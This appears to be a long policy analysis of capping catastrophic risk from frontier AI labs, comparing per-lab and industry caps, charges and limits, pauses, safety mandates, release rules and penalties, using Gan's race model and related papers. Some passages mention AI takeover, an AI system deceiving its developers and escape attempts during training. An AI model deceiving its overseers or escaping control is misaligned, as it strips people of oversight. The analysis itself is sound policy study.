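If the labs' hazards add up, the cap on each lab has to tighten as more labs enter. At 1 percent a month each, five labs would create a cumulative risk of 59 percent over 18 months, compared with 42 percent for three. To keep the total at 42 percent, the regulator would have to lower each lab's limit to 0.6 percent a month. The three existing labs would then have to slow down because two more had entered the market.

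An industry cap limits total risk to the same level no matter how many labs there are. But a new lab needs an allowance before it can do any risky work. If the existing labs hold all the allowances and won't sell, the cap protects them from competition. The government could hold some allowances back for new labs, or re-auction all of them every few months so that no lab owned a permanent share.

A charge lets any lab enter if it is willing to pay, but a fixed rate doesn't stop total risk from rising as labs enter. In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the sum that V must match from 8.25 to 10.6 percent a month. If the rate t stays at 2, total risk rises from 33 to about 41 percent. With an unchanged cap per lab, it rises to about 42 percent, because the law allows the fourth lab as much hazard as each of the other three. An industry-wide cap keeps total risk at 33 percent.

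### When is a charge better than a limit?

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares charges with limits. It starts from the fact that a regulator who knows all the costs and benefits can get the same result with either, so any difference must come from what the regulator doesn't know.

Suppose the regulator is unsure how much each further unit of safety will cost companies. If it sets a charge and the cost turns out higher than expected, companies provide too little safety. If it sets a limit, they provide the required safety but may spend too much on it. Weitzman's result, in simplified notation, is:

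advantage of a charge = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how steeply the cost of each further unit of safety rises, b is how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² measures the uncertainty about cost. A charge is better than a limit when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller. More uncertainty about cost increases the advantage of whichever is better.

Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. The government could offer a price per flight and let airlines decide how many to fly, so the cheapest suppliers would provide the flights. But too few flights would be disastrous, and extra ones useless. Because the benefit changes abruptly at the required number, it is better to order that number, even at a higher cost.

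How bad an AI catastrophe would be doesn't determine whether a limit is better than a charge, because Weitzman's formula depends on how the benefit of each further cut in risk changes as risk falls. Cutting the risk from 11 to 10 percent prevents as many expected deaths as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. So if the law regulates the probability itself, b is close to zero and a charge does better under the formula.

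The case for a limit is stronger when the law regulates something that leads to danger, such as the pace of research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the benefit of slowing down changes abruptly at the safety threshold, as it does with the rescue flights. If a charge on research were set slightly too low, labs could cross that threshold.

Weitzman's formula also assumes that uncertainty about cost is small, but it isn't small for AI labs, because nobody has measured the prize or how much a head start helps. When the regulator doesn't know b and c either, Weitzman expects planners to prefer limits in many cases, because limits are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. He also shows that the case for limits is stronger when safety costs companies most at the times it is most valuable. This may be true near the end of an AI race, when the prize is closest and the hazard is highest.

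*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026), which shares its title with Weitzman's paper, gives another argument for limits. Kang's regulator knows the average harm from an activity but not who causes most of it, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case. For a harmful activity, that policy is a ceiling, even though the regulator could use any schedule of prices. A tax mainly discourages the people who value the activity least. Those who value it most will pay the tax and carry on, and they may also be the ones who do the most harm. If the regulator knows that they do less harm, a uniform tax can be the best policy. By the same reasoning, a charge on AI research would work badly if the labs most determined to win were also the most dangerous. However, Kang models a large number of consumers, not a few companies racing each other.

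### The case for a charge

A charge applies to every unit of risk, including units below the limit. If a lab doesn't want to go faster, a cap gives it no reason to become safer, but a charge still does. When safety improves, labs at a binding cap use all of the improvement to go faster, while labs under a charge would let part of it reduce risk.

A charge also does less damage than a cap when assessors underestimate hazard. Suppose they estimate every lab's hazard at half its true value, and the labs know the truth. Under the cap designed to hold the risk to 33 percent, the labs would create twice the intended hazard, and the risk would be about 55 percent. Under the charge of t = 2, they would pay half of what they should, but their own fear of catastrophe would still restrain them, and the risk would be about 46 percent. A cap does protect the public from errors about the prize, however,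 so the safer instrument depends on whether the government understands the prize or the danger less well.

Weitzman found that charges do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because the companies that can reduce harm most cheaply then make most of the reductions. This advantage is probably small for frontier AI, where a few labs use similar methods. If safety is expensive for one lab, it is likely to be expensive for all.

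Another argument for taxes is practical. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others, says governments could act quickly by using their existing tax systems to price activities they can measure, without prescribing technical requirements. But a tax authority can't measure the probability of catastrophe. It could tax compute, which would charge a careful lab as much as a reckless one that uses the same amount, or it could rely on the same assessors that a cap needs. The assessors' job is slightly easier under a cap, because they only have to decide whether a lab is above the limit, while a tax on risk requires a precise figure for every lab.

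*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that the best policy for a regulator who doesn't know how developers learn about a technology's dangers is a fixed tax combined with a hard quota. The argument applies best when harms are rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster makes developers more confident that the technology is safe. They may then expand just before a disaster, and the quota limits how far they can go. The regulator can raise or lower the quota as its view of the danger changes.

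The tax could reward AI labs for staying below the limit, and the limit would hold if the prize turned out to be much larger than expected. The combination would still depend on the assessors' estimates, and a limit too low for any lab to meet would stop development.

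## Can a developer get under the cap, and how long would it take?

If none of a developer's options satisfies a cap, no change in fines or prizes can make it comply. In the example of the Fast and Careful labs, suppose a Careful lab creates a hazard of 2 percent a month instead of half a percent. A cap of 1 percent then rules out both choices, so even if both labs want to obey, neither can do so by developing carefully.

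A developer could stop training new models, but that may not be enough if much of the hazard comes from the models it already has.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard comes from the model a lab already has in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger one, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines the two:

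hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace) × exp(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. It is measured by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

If a lab takes twice as long to make the same gain in capability, its total step hazard stays the same and its total state hazard doubles, before counting any new safety knowledge. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the added state hazard.

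Gan's scenario has a 75 percent risk over an 18-month takeoff, and the two kinds of hazard are equal at full speed. A lab that stops training ends its step hazard, which halves the total on the first day. The table shows how long each of three equal labs would then need to get below a cap of 1 percent a month. Gan does not report these figures, but they follow from the paper's equations.

| Lab stops at the end of | Hazard just before | Hazard just after | Wait with all compute on safety research | Wait with 5 percent of compute on safety research |
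|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1.2 percent | 0.6 percent | None | None |
| Month 15 | 3.4 percent | 1.7 percent | 2 months | 6 months |
| Month 16 | 5.8 percent | 2.9 percent | 5 months | 12 months |
| Month 17 | 12 percent | 6 percent | 8 months | 21 months |

A lab that stops at the end of month 12 complies immediately. If it stops five months later, it stays over the cap for another eight months even if it does nothing but safety research. At its usual safety budget of 5 percent, it stays over for almost two years.

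### When delay adds risk

A pause has a benefit and a cost. Let m be the safety knowledge that a lab gains in a month, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly state hazard of the current model. If the lab later resumes at the pace it would have kept anyway, a short pause saves, per month:

hazard saved = mA − w

At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086 at the usual safety budget, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the industry's summed hazard. Near the end, little hazard lies ahead and the current model is already dangerous, so a pause can add risk. Gan finds that this starts after month 15.9, or after month 16.7 if the lab moves its research compute to safety, or after month 14.8 if it uses all its compute to serve customers.

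If developers learn nothing from safety research, m is zero and the research does not reduce risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise the cumulative risk by 5.4 points, from 75 to about 80 percent.

The one exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. The lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so it later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk. The exception also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rushing to catch up creates disproportionately more danger, an early pause could raise the risk too.

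### Two promises

A government that slows its AI companies will probably want to limit the delay as well as the danger, because a foreign rival could overtake them. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a government can guarantee both limits.

The cap limits catastrophic risk to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent for the industry. There is also a deadline, which requires every level of capability, not only the last, to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. It covers every level because a rival could take the lead at any point. The 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

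The government has to make both promises before it knows how much safety research achieves. Gan represents the productivity of that research with a parameter, a. At a = 1, a month of research at the usual safety budget removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At a = 0.5, the same research adds half as much to S. A promise is a guarantee only if it holds at every value of a that the government can't rule out.

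The final model determines how much the labs must learn. If they had no safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month for the industry, which is 57 times the cap and means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The labs must therefore learn enough about safety to halve the hazard about 5.8 times before the takeoff ends.

There is a limit to how fast this can happen. Gan assumes that a lab that raises its safety budget from 5 percent of its compute to all of it learns only 2.7 times as fast. At a = 1, each halving then takes at least 2.9 months, and all of them take at least 17.2 months. In general, with h as the final model's unprotected state hazard and c as the industry's cap:

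minimum time in months = ln(h/c) / (0.236 × a)

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If a is below 0.57, the minimum time is longer than that, and the labs can't keep both promises on any schedule. Pausing at a different time or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because the labs can't learn any faster.

A productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation has every chip doing safety research for the full 30 months, which leaves none to build the final model.

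### Learning first

To find out what is enough, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, a lab freezes its capabilities and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original full-speed path exactly one year late.

The second phase is feasible because a lab's compute quadruples in a year, so 12.5 percent of it can do the work that 50 percent would have done a year earlier. The lab can put the other 87.5 percent into safety research, and it finishes in month 30.

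This policy fulfills both promises if the productivity a is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the cumulative risk is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Nobody knows whether another policy would work if a is between 0.57 and 0.69. The last two rows of the table show the results of Gan's formulas for the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent.

| Cap for each lab | Risk at full speed | Minimum time at a = 1 | No policy works if a is below | Learn-then-replay works if a is at least |
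|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percent a month | 75 percent | 17 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 1 percent a month | 75 percent | 19 months | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1 percent a month | 25 percent | 13 months | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The policy also requires the first model to be under the cap already, because the labs start with no safety knowledge. In the 75 percent scenario, that model's state hazard is about 0.08 percent a month per lab, so it meets a cap of 1 percent. But a cap as strict as the aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour would be about 1,000 times lower than that hazard, and every lab would break it on the first day just by keeping its model in use.

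Under learn-then-replay, customers would get no service until month 30. Over five years, they would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received. If the government could rule out any productivity below 1, a version with 7.5 months of learning and 39 percent of compute for customers after that would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services, and a risk of up to 8 percent would remain.

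Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do. This is hard to reconcile with 30 months without customers, since the labs would have to buy the chips with outside funding. If compute grew more slowly, the second phase would need a larger share of it and leave less for safety.

The policy also depends on lessons from weak models still applying to strong ones. If half the knowledge loses its value during the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at a = 1.

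If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, it's better to wait before pausing. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which labs move their research compute to safety, and finds that the best one starts in month 9 and cuts the total risk from 75 to 27 percent. But none of these pauses keeps the labs under a risk cap of 1.6 percent a month. If the cap were about three times as high, a pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8 to comply. Labs that paused earlier would learn too little about the final models, and labs that paused later would already have broken the cap.

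### What a year of delay can buy

In Gan's race model, the best common rule with at most 12 months of delay leaves a risk of 47 percent, compared with 6 percent with no limit on delay. Under the 12-month rule, labs put 7.7 percent of their compute into capability research. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the lowest risk with a year's delay is 43 percent.

The same year of delay can achieve far more if labs also do more safety research. The 47 percent result comes from a policy that keeps the safety budget at 5 percent of compute and gives all the freed compute to customers. The table compares this policy with others that delay AI by up to a year, all at a = 1.

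| Policy | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no delay | 75 percent |
| Full speed until the 1.6 percent cap binds, then just slow enough to comply | 64.5 percent |
| 7.7 percent of compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety | 47 percent |
| 12-month pause from month 1.5, with research compute moved to safety | 20 percent |
| 7.7 percent of compute on capability research, 25 percent on safety | 16 percent |
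| Learn-then-replay, with all spare compute on safety | 2 percent |

Labs can comply with a monthly cap in every month and still leave a catastrophic risk of 64.5 percent if they slow down only when the cap binds. Doing safety research first also complies, and lowers the risk to 2 percent. Labs have a commercial reason to choose the riskier course, because it lets them keep serving customers. A government that wants the lower risk would have to require early safety research as well as the cap.

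### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan acknowledges. Gan gets the 8.3 percent a month by working backwards from a guess in the AI Futures Project's example, where assessors expect a risk cap to cut the chance of takeover from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect.

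A different guess could reverse the conclusion. If the assessors had expected the cap to leave a 60 percent risk, the same method would give a productivity estimate less than half as high. Meeting the 1.6 percent cap would then take at least 32 months, two more than the deadline allows.

Amodei argues that current AI models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in the past few years. Gan finds this encouraging, but points out that the argument includes no figure that a regulator could use.

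*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the measures against losing control of AI in companies' published safety plans were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. This is only indirect evidence about productivity, since a company may know more than it publishes and a research field can improve quickly from a weak start.

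Testing the same safety method on several generations of models might provide better evidence, since it would show whether the benefits carry over. But a test measures only how often a model misbehaves in that test, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that rate into a monthly probability of catastrophe.

### If no lab can meet the cap

Suppose the government has promised both the 1.6 percent cap and the 12-month deadline, but safety research turns out to be half as productive as the government hoped. The labs need at least 34 months to learn enough to get under the cap, but they have only 30. The government must break one of its promises or order the labs to stop.

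A developer could **halt training and withdraw models**. Withdrawing a model removes its state hazard, which a pause in training cannot do. If a lab stopped at the end of month 17 and went back to its model from month 12, its hazard would fall from 12 percent a month to about 0.4 percent on Gan's numbers, well under a cap of 1 percent.

That calculation assumes the withdrawn model is harmless in storage. Someone could still steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. Withdrawal also doesn't reduce the risk from copies that have already left the company's control. Labs would have to keep running the model in isolation to study it, or they might never learn enough to release it again.

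Developers may also keep making some progress during a halt. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they might generate training data for later use, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

One option is to extend the deadline. At half the assumed productivity, the final model would arrive at least 16 months late, and at a quarter, at least 51 months late. Labs that slow down only when the cap forces them to would take longer than these minimums.

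More time under the cap can increase the total risk, because a low hazard adds up over many months. Gan finds that when research is half as productive, labs that slow down only when the cap binds finish 25 months late and face a cumulative risk of 82 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. That result assumes that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent when research is weaker. If the models' underlying danger stays the same instead, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, and the cap lowers it to 88 percent with a delay of 33 months.

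The government could **loosen the limit** and keep the 12-month deadline. The formula also gives the lowest cap it could hope to guarantee by then, which is 2.7 percent a month for each lab at half the productivity and 16 percent at a quarter. If all three labs used the full 16 percent, the risk of catastrophe in a single month would be 38 percent. The AI Futures Project would let the limit rise if China sped up, which amounts to keeping the deadline at the expense of safety.

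Labs could also try to build a less dangerous final model. Halving the model's unprotected hazard saves at least 2.9 months of safety research at a = 1, and nearly six months at half that productivity.

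## How would developers adapt to safety rules while still racing?

Most AI safety rules regulate something narrower than total risk, such as how much a company spends on safety or when it may release a model. A developer can obey such a rule and keep racing by changing whatever the rule doesn't cover. These responses are legal, so stricter enforcement would not stop them.

### Spending more on safety and going faster

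Gan's race model normally fixes each lab's safety research at 5 percent of its compute. The table shows the results when every lab must devote a larger share to safety but can still choose its own pace.

| Safety research | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of compute | 50 percent of compute | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
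| 10 percent | 58.9 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

Labs speed up because the extra safety research makes delay less valuable. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V, the fall in total hazard from that month, is at least 8.25 percentage points. When labs know more about safety, they face less hazard, so a month of delay removes less of it. V at the old pace falls below 8.25 points, so the labs go faster. At a safety share of 25 percent, they go as fast as they can, putting all their remaining compute into capability research and none into serving customers.

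If the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent, the higher safety share would have cut the risk to about 46 percent. Gan does not report this figure, but it follows from the paper's equations. The labs' speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement, much as it does when safety research becomes more productive.

A safety requirement therefore still lowers the risk in this model. Most of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent comes from the labs' existing race, which the requirement does not slow, rather than from offsetting.

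A risk cap would stop the worst of this. By the same equations, with a safety share of 25 percent, each racing lab would still have a hazard of about 12 percent in its last month, which a cap of 1 percent would forbid. But the cap wouldn't end offsetting, since a lab at its limit can still turn safety improvements into speed.

### What audits can do under the White House Accord

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on their pace. Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from arriving early. The Accord could lower the risk if the audits led to more or better safety research, and the table gives a rough idea of how much that might help. Writing the same audits into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

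The Accord does not set a minimum for safety spending, so a share of 25 percent is a generous guess at what audits could achieve. But the labs in Gan's model have more room to speed up than real ones. Their payoff leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by cutting customers off, whereas a real lab needs that income to pay for chips. For the same reason, Gan's labs would move compute from customers to safety if they were free to choose, so the model can't explain why companies might spend too little on safety.

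It also treats safety as a budget, but an auditor's most useful work may be something else, such as discovering that an AI system deceives its developers and persuading the board to withdraw it. Gan says the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. Outsiders may not find out either, because the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

### Leaving safety to the customer

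Many businesses adapt general-purpose models for fields such as medicine or law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that the original developer may do less safety work when the law puts the burden of safety on these businesses. The research later appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

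The simplest version of their model has two stages. A developer first brings a model up to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it and may add more. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. If they share it equally, and with the simplest costs in the paper, each firm's payoff is:

payoff = final safety / 2 − (own contribution)²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, because any further contribution would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.5.

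Suppose the law then requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeded without the rule. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 alone before it can sell anything. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and the product becomes less safe. The table gives the results for several rules, calculated from the paper's formulas.

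| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

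In this example, a legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than it would be without the law. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before. Above 0.5, the product is safer, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist in business.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum of this kind can backfire whenever the two firms share the revenue and their costs rise with the square of their contributions. The harmful range is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. In a revised version of the paper, they add that a minimum for the developer alone never backfires.

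When all labs choose at the same time, a slack cap, meaning one they would respect anyway, changes nothing. But here the minimum of 0.4 lowers safety even though the firms reach 0.5 without it. The developer moves first, and if it contributed nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25 without the law but would have to reach 0.4 with it. A slack cap on AI risk could do similar harm if it applied only to companies that act after the developer.

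Strong minimums for both firms make both better off. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own contribution but gets only half of the revenue, so both contribute less than would be best for the pair. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A law makes the promise credible, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

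The model suits ordinary product safety better than catastrophic risk. It has only one developer, so there is no race, and customers pay more for a safer product. The specialist can also make up for anything the developer neglects. In practice, a hospital can add checks to a medical chatbot, but those checks come too late to catch an escape attempt during training.

PYMNTS notes that US states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and insurance, while federal policymakers have focused on the developers of advanced models. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are exceptions because they apply to developers.

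If assessors counted the danger from a neglected model against its developer, a risk cap would keep the developer from leaving safety work to its customers. But if they gave the developer credit for safeguards that customers must add by law, it could still leave that work to them.

### Racing to an earlier stage

Rules about releasing a model can move competition to the stage before its release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares several such rules. The preprint is labeled "preliminary and incomplete" and has not passed peer review.

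Qi models two firms whose products improve with development time. Better products also do less harm. The first firm to release wins most of the market, 70 percent in Qi's main example. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, while the best release time for society would be 2.64. Competition brings release forward to 0.38, when the product has reached only 32 percent of its maximum quality.

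A minimum quality standard solves the problem in this model. If the law requires the quality that a product reaches at time 2.64, neither firm can release sooner. Both release as soon as they meet the standard, because by then they would lose more by waiting than they would gain from further improvement. A tax equal to the social harm would delay release only to time 0.78, because each firm would still want to be first.

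Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes products worse. A firm would have to announce that its product was finished, then leave it unchanged while a regulator reviewed it. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but the product would be at only 17 percent of its maximum quality.

The paper's proof does not support this. The wait delays a firm's income by the same amount whether it goes first or second, so it reduces both payoffs by the same factor, which cancels out when the firm decides whether to go first. Both firms would therefore announce at 0.38, as they did before the law, and release at 0.57 with the same quality. In Qi's example, society would even gain slightly, because an early release does more harm than good and the wait postpones it.

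A second problem is that Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38. If one firm releases then, the other would earn about 40 percent more by waiting until 2.40, so only one firm should release that early. Neither correction affects the case for a minimum standard, which still prevents early release.

Qi acknowledges that a wait would improve quality if firms could keep working on the product during the review. Qi says China's pre-release approval system prevents this, but has no evidence on whether quality has suffered. Qi also warns that standards can cause delays. The European Union has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI Act, and companies can't work towards a standard that nobody has defined. A risk cap would have the same weakness if companies didn't know how assessors would judge them.

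The assumption that a better product is a safer one matters most for catastrophic risk. In Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, danger instead rises with capability. A lab that works on a model for longer before release may build a more dangerous one and use it internally in the meantime. While the US government vets a finished model for up to a month, the developer can keep training the next one.

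A cap like the AI Futures Project's would also cover work done before release, but a lab could still spread its risk over time. If a training run carried a 1.5 percent risk, the lab might stretch it over two months to stay under a monthly cap of 1 percent, although the total risk would be the same.

### Would a cap protect the largest companies?

A safety rule can change which companies compete as well as how they behave. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist leaves the market if the required safety level is too high for it to make a profit. In Qi's model, a firm that develops much more slowly than its rival may leave because it would gain too little from finishing second.

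Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects large companies from new competitors. Part of this argument applies to a risk cap, because assessors' visits and safety cases cost money, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for them more easily than a new lab.

But the cap itself would mainly restrict the leaders. On the full-speed path in Gan's 75 percent scenario, a lab doesn't reach a hazard of 1 percent a month until month 12. If the leader had to slow down at that point, a lab six months behind could continue at full speed for another six months and close much of the gap. This helps competition, but more labs could then reach the most dangerous stage together. If their hazards add up, the total risk would be higher than if one lab had gone first.

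A compute quota would do less to close the gap. If every lab may use 5 percent of its compute for capability research, a lab with four times as much compute as another would also have four times as much for research. In Gan's model, the larger lab would progress twice as fast at the same level of capability.

Having fewer competitors might also be safer, which Qi calls the "concentration paradox". In Qi's example, the first release would come at 0.17 with three firms, instead of 0.38 with two, because each firm that isn't first gets a smaller share of the market. A merger that reduced the number of racing labs from three to two would also lower the risk in Gan's model.

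Both results depend on firms being free to choose their pace. Under Gan's common rule, the number of labs doesn't affect their pace. In Qi's example, all firms would wait for the minimum standard, however many there were. A limit that binds every competitor therefore weakens the safety argument for letting AI companies merge.

How a government divides the permitted risk could encourage companies to merge or split. Under a separate cap of 1 percent a month for each lab, three labs create a cumulative risk of up to 42 percent over 18 months. If two of them merged and had to share one limit, that would fall to 30 percent. But a company could also set up a second lab to get a second limit, and four labs would raise the total to 51 percent. A legislator could prevent this by applying one limit to all labs under common ownership. Under an industry-wide cap, a lab that couldn't buy a rival's allowance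 might acquire the rival to get it.

Companies that tried to agree on a cap among themselves could face antitrust problems. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Under US Department of Justice guidance, qualifying joint research and standard-setting are assessed case by case. Gan argues for treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

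### Should the law limit risk or something easier to measure?

A regulator can measure compute, spending and release dates far more easily than the probability of catastrophe, and might therefore use one of them as a proxy for risk. But labs compete in several ways at once, so if the law restricts only one, they can change the others.

Some proxies work much better than others. In Gan's takeoff model, requiring 25 percent of compute for safety leaves a risk of 53.6 percent if labs choose their own pace. If the law also limited capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, the risk would be 16 percent, because the second rule also limits speed, which wins the race. The AI Futures Project's compute quota limits speed too.

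Labs in Gan's model can't respond to a compute limit by finding better algorithms, as real labs could, because the model fixes how much progress a given amount of compute produces. A real lab that learned to do the same research with half the compute could obey a limit that halved its research compute without slowing down. Under the Sanders-Casar bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations per training run, a lab might train several smaller models instead, or get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same effect.

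A risk cap would count those improvements if they made catastrophe more likely, however the lab achieved them, but it depends on the assessors' estimates of the risk. A government could use both kinds of rule. A limit on research compute would restrain the pace even if the assessors underestimated the risk, and they could recommend lowering the limit when labs found ways to make faster progress with the same chips.

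## What would make a developer obey a cap it would gain by breaking?

Although a hard cap formally rules out some choices, a lab can still make them, and the law can change only what happens to the lab afterward. The cap therefore works through penalties, and to set them the regulator again needs some idea of what labs stand to gain by breaking it.

Suppose a lab gains G if it breaks the cap and gets away with it. The government catches it with probability q, which leaves the lab worse off by L than if it had escaped. Breaking the cap then earns the lab G − qL on average, so a lab that looks only at its payoff obeys if:

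q × L ≥ G

If the gain is $300 billion and the chance of detection is one half, the loss must be at least $600 billion.

The $300 billion is hypothetical, but Gan's race model suggests the right order of magnitude. Suppose a cap keeps three labs at a pace that holds the total risk to 33 percent, and one of them secretly raises its research share from 3.1 to 25 percent. It finishes about 15 months before its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 60 percent. Its expected payoff rises by about 16 percent, even allowing for the extra danger to itself, while the total risk rises to about 47 percent. These figures follow from the paper's equations, though Gan does not report this case. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and 16 percent of that is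 $200 billion. The comparison is rough because a valuation is not the same as a payoff in the model.

The loss can include the gain itself. If the government takes back whatever the lab gained, any further penalty only has to make up for the times when the lab escapes:

further penalty ≥ G × (1 − q) / q

The table applies both formulas to a gain of $300 billion.

| Chance of detection | Total loss needed | Further penalty needed if the lab also loses its gain |
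|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $3,000 billion | $2,700 billion |
| 50 percent | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| 90 percent | $333 billion | $33 billion |
| 99 percent | $303 billion | $3 billion |

If the government can take away what a developer gains by breaking the cap, the further penalty needed to deter it falls by almost nine tenths when the chance of detection rises from 50 to 90 percent.

### Fines and bans

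Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) implies a maximum fine for OpenAI of about $1.5 billion. Even on revenue of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. If the chance of detection were one in two, a company facing the $1.5 billion fine would expect to pay $750 million, which is 1/400 of the hypothetical gain.

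The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. A ban takes away sales, so the company loses more when the model is more valuable. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know whether the gain is $30 billion or $300 billion, as it would when setting a fine.

To deter a breach, however, the ban must leave a lab that gets caught worse off than if it had obeyed. Withdrawing only the offending model would put the lab back where it would have been, so it would lose nothing by trying. The ban could also cover the lab's older models, for example, or stop it from releasing new ones for a year.

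An EU ban would also leave the lab free to sell elsewhere and to use the model in its own research. If the prize goes to whoever builds the next model first, the lab might accept a long ban on selling the current one. A regulator enforcing a cap on total risk would need the power to stop training and internal use as well as sales.

Companies may also doubt that a government would impose a severe sanction. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) warns that the failure of a leading lab could interrupt important safety work and send its staff and assets to less scrupulous developers, including foreign ones. A government might hesitate for that reason, or because hospitals and banks depend on the lab's products. If executives see a one-in-three chance that the government would impose the sanction, the threatened loss has to be three times as large to deter them as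 much as a certain one.

The government also has to catch the lab in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements between countries, finds that the time to respond to a secret advance shrinks, and that less time requires more monitoring. A domestic regulator has a similar problem near the end of a takeoff, when the hazard can more than double in a month.

### When a company cannot pay

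A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it is unable to pay all the damages it owes.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, and Anthropic's at $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Neither company could pay $600 billion out of earnings. The money would have to come from the value of the company itself, which may fall once investors learn the company broke the law.

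If a company would gain G by breaking the cap and can lose at most W, no penalty will deter it unless the chance of detection is at least G/W. For a gain of $300 billion, that minimum is 24 percent if the company is worth $1.25 trillion and 75 percent if it is worth $400 billion. If it is worth less than $300 billion, even certain detection is not enough. Raising the legal penalty above what the company is worth makes no difference.

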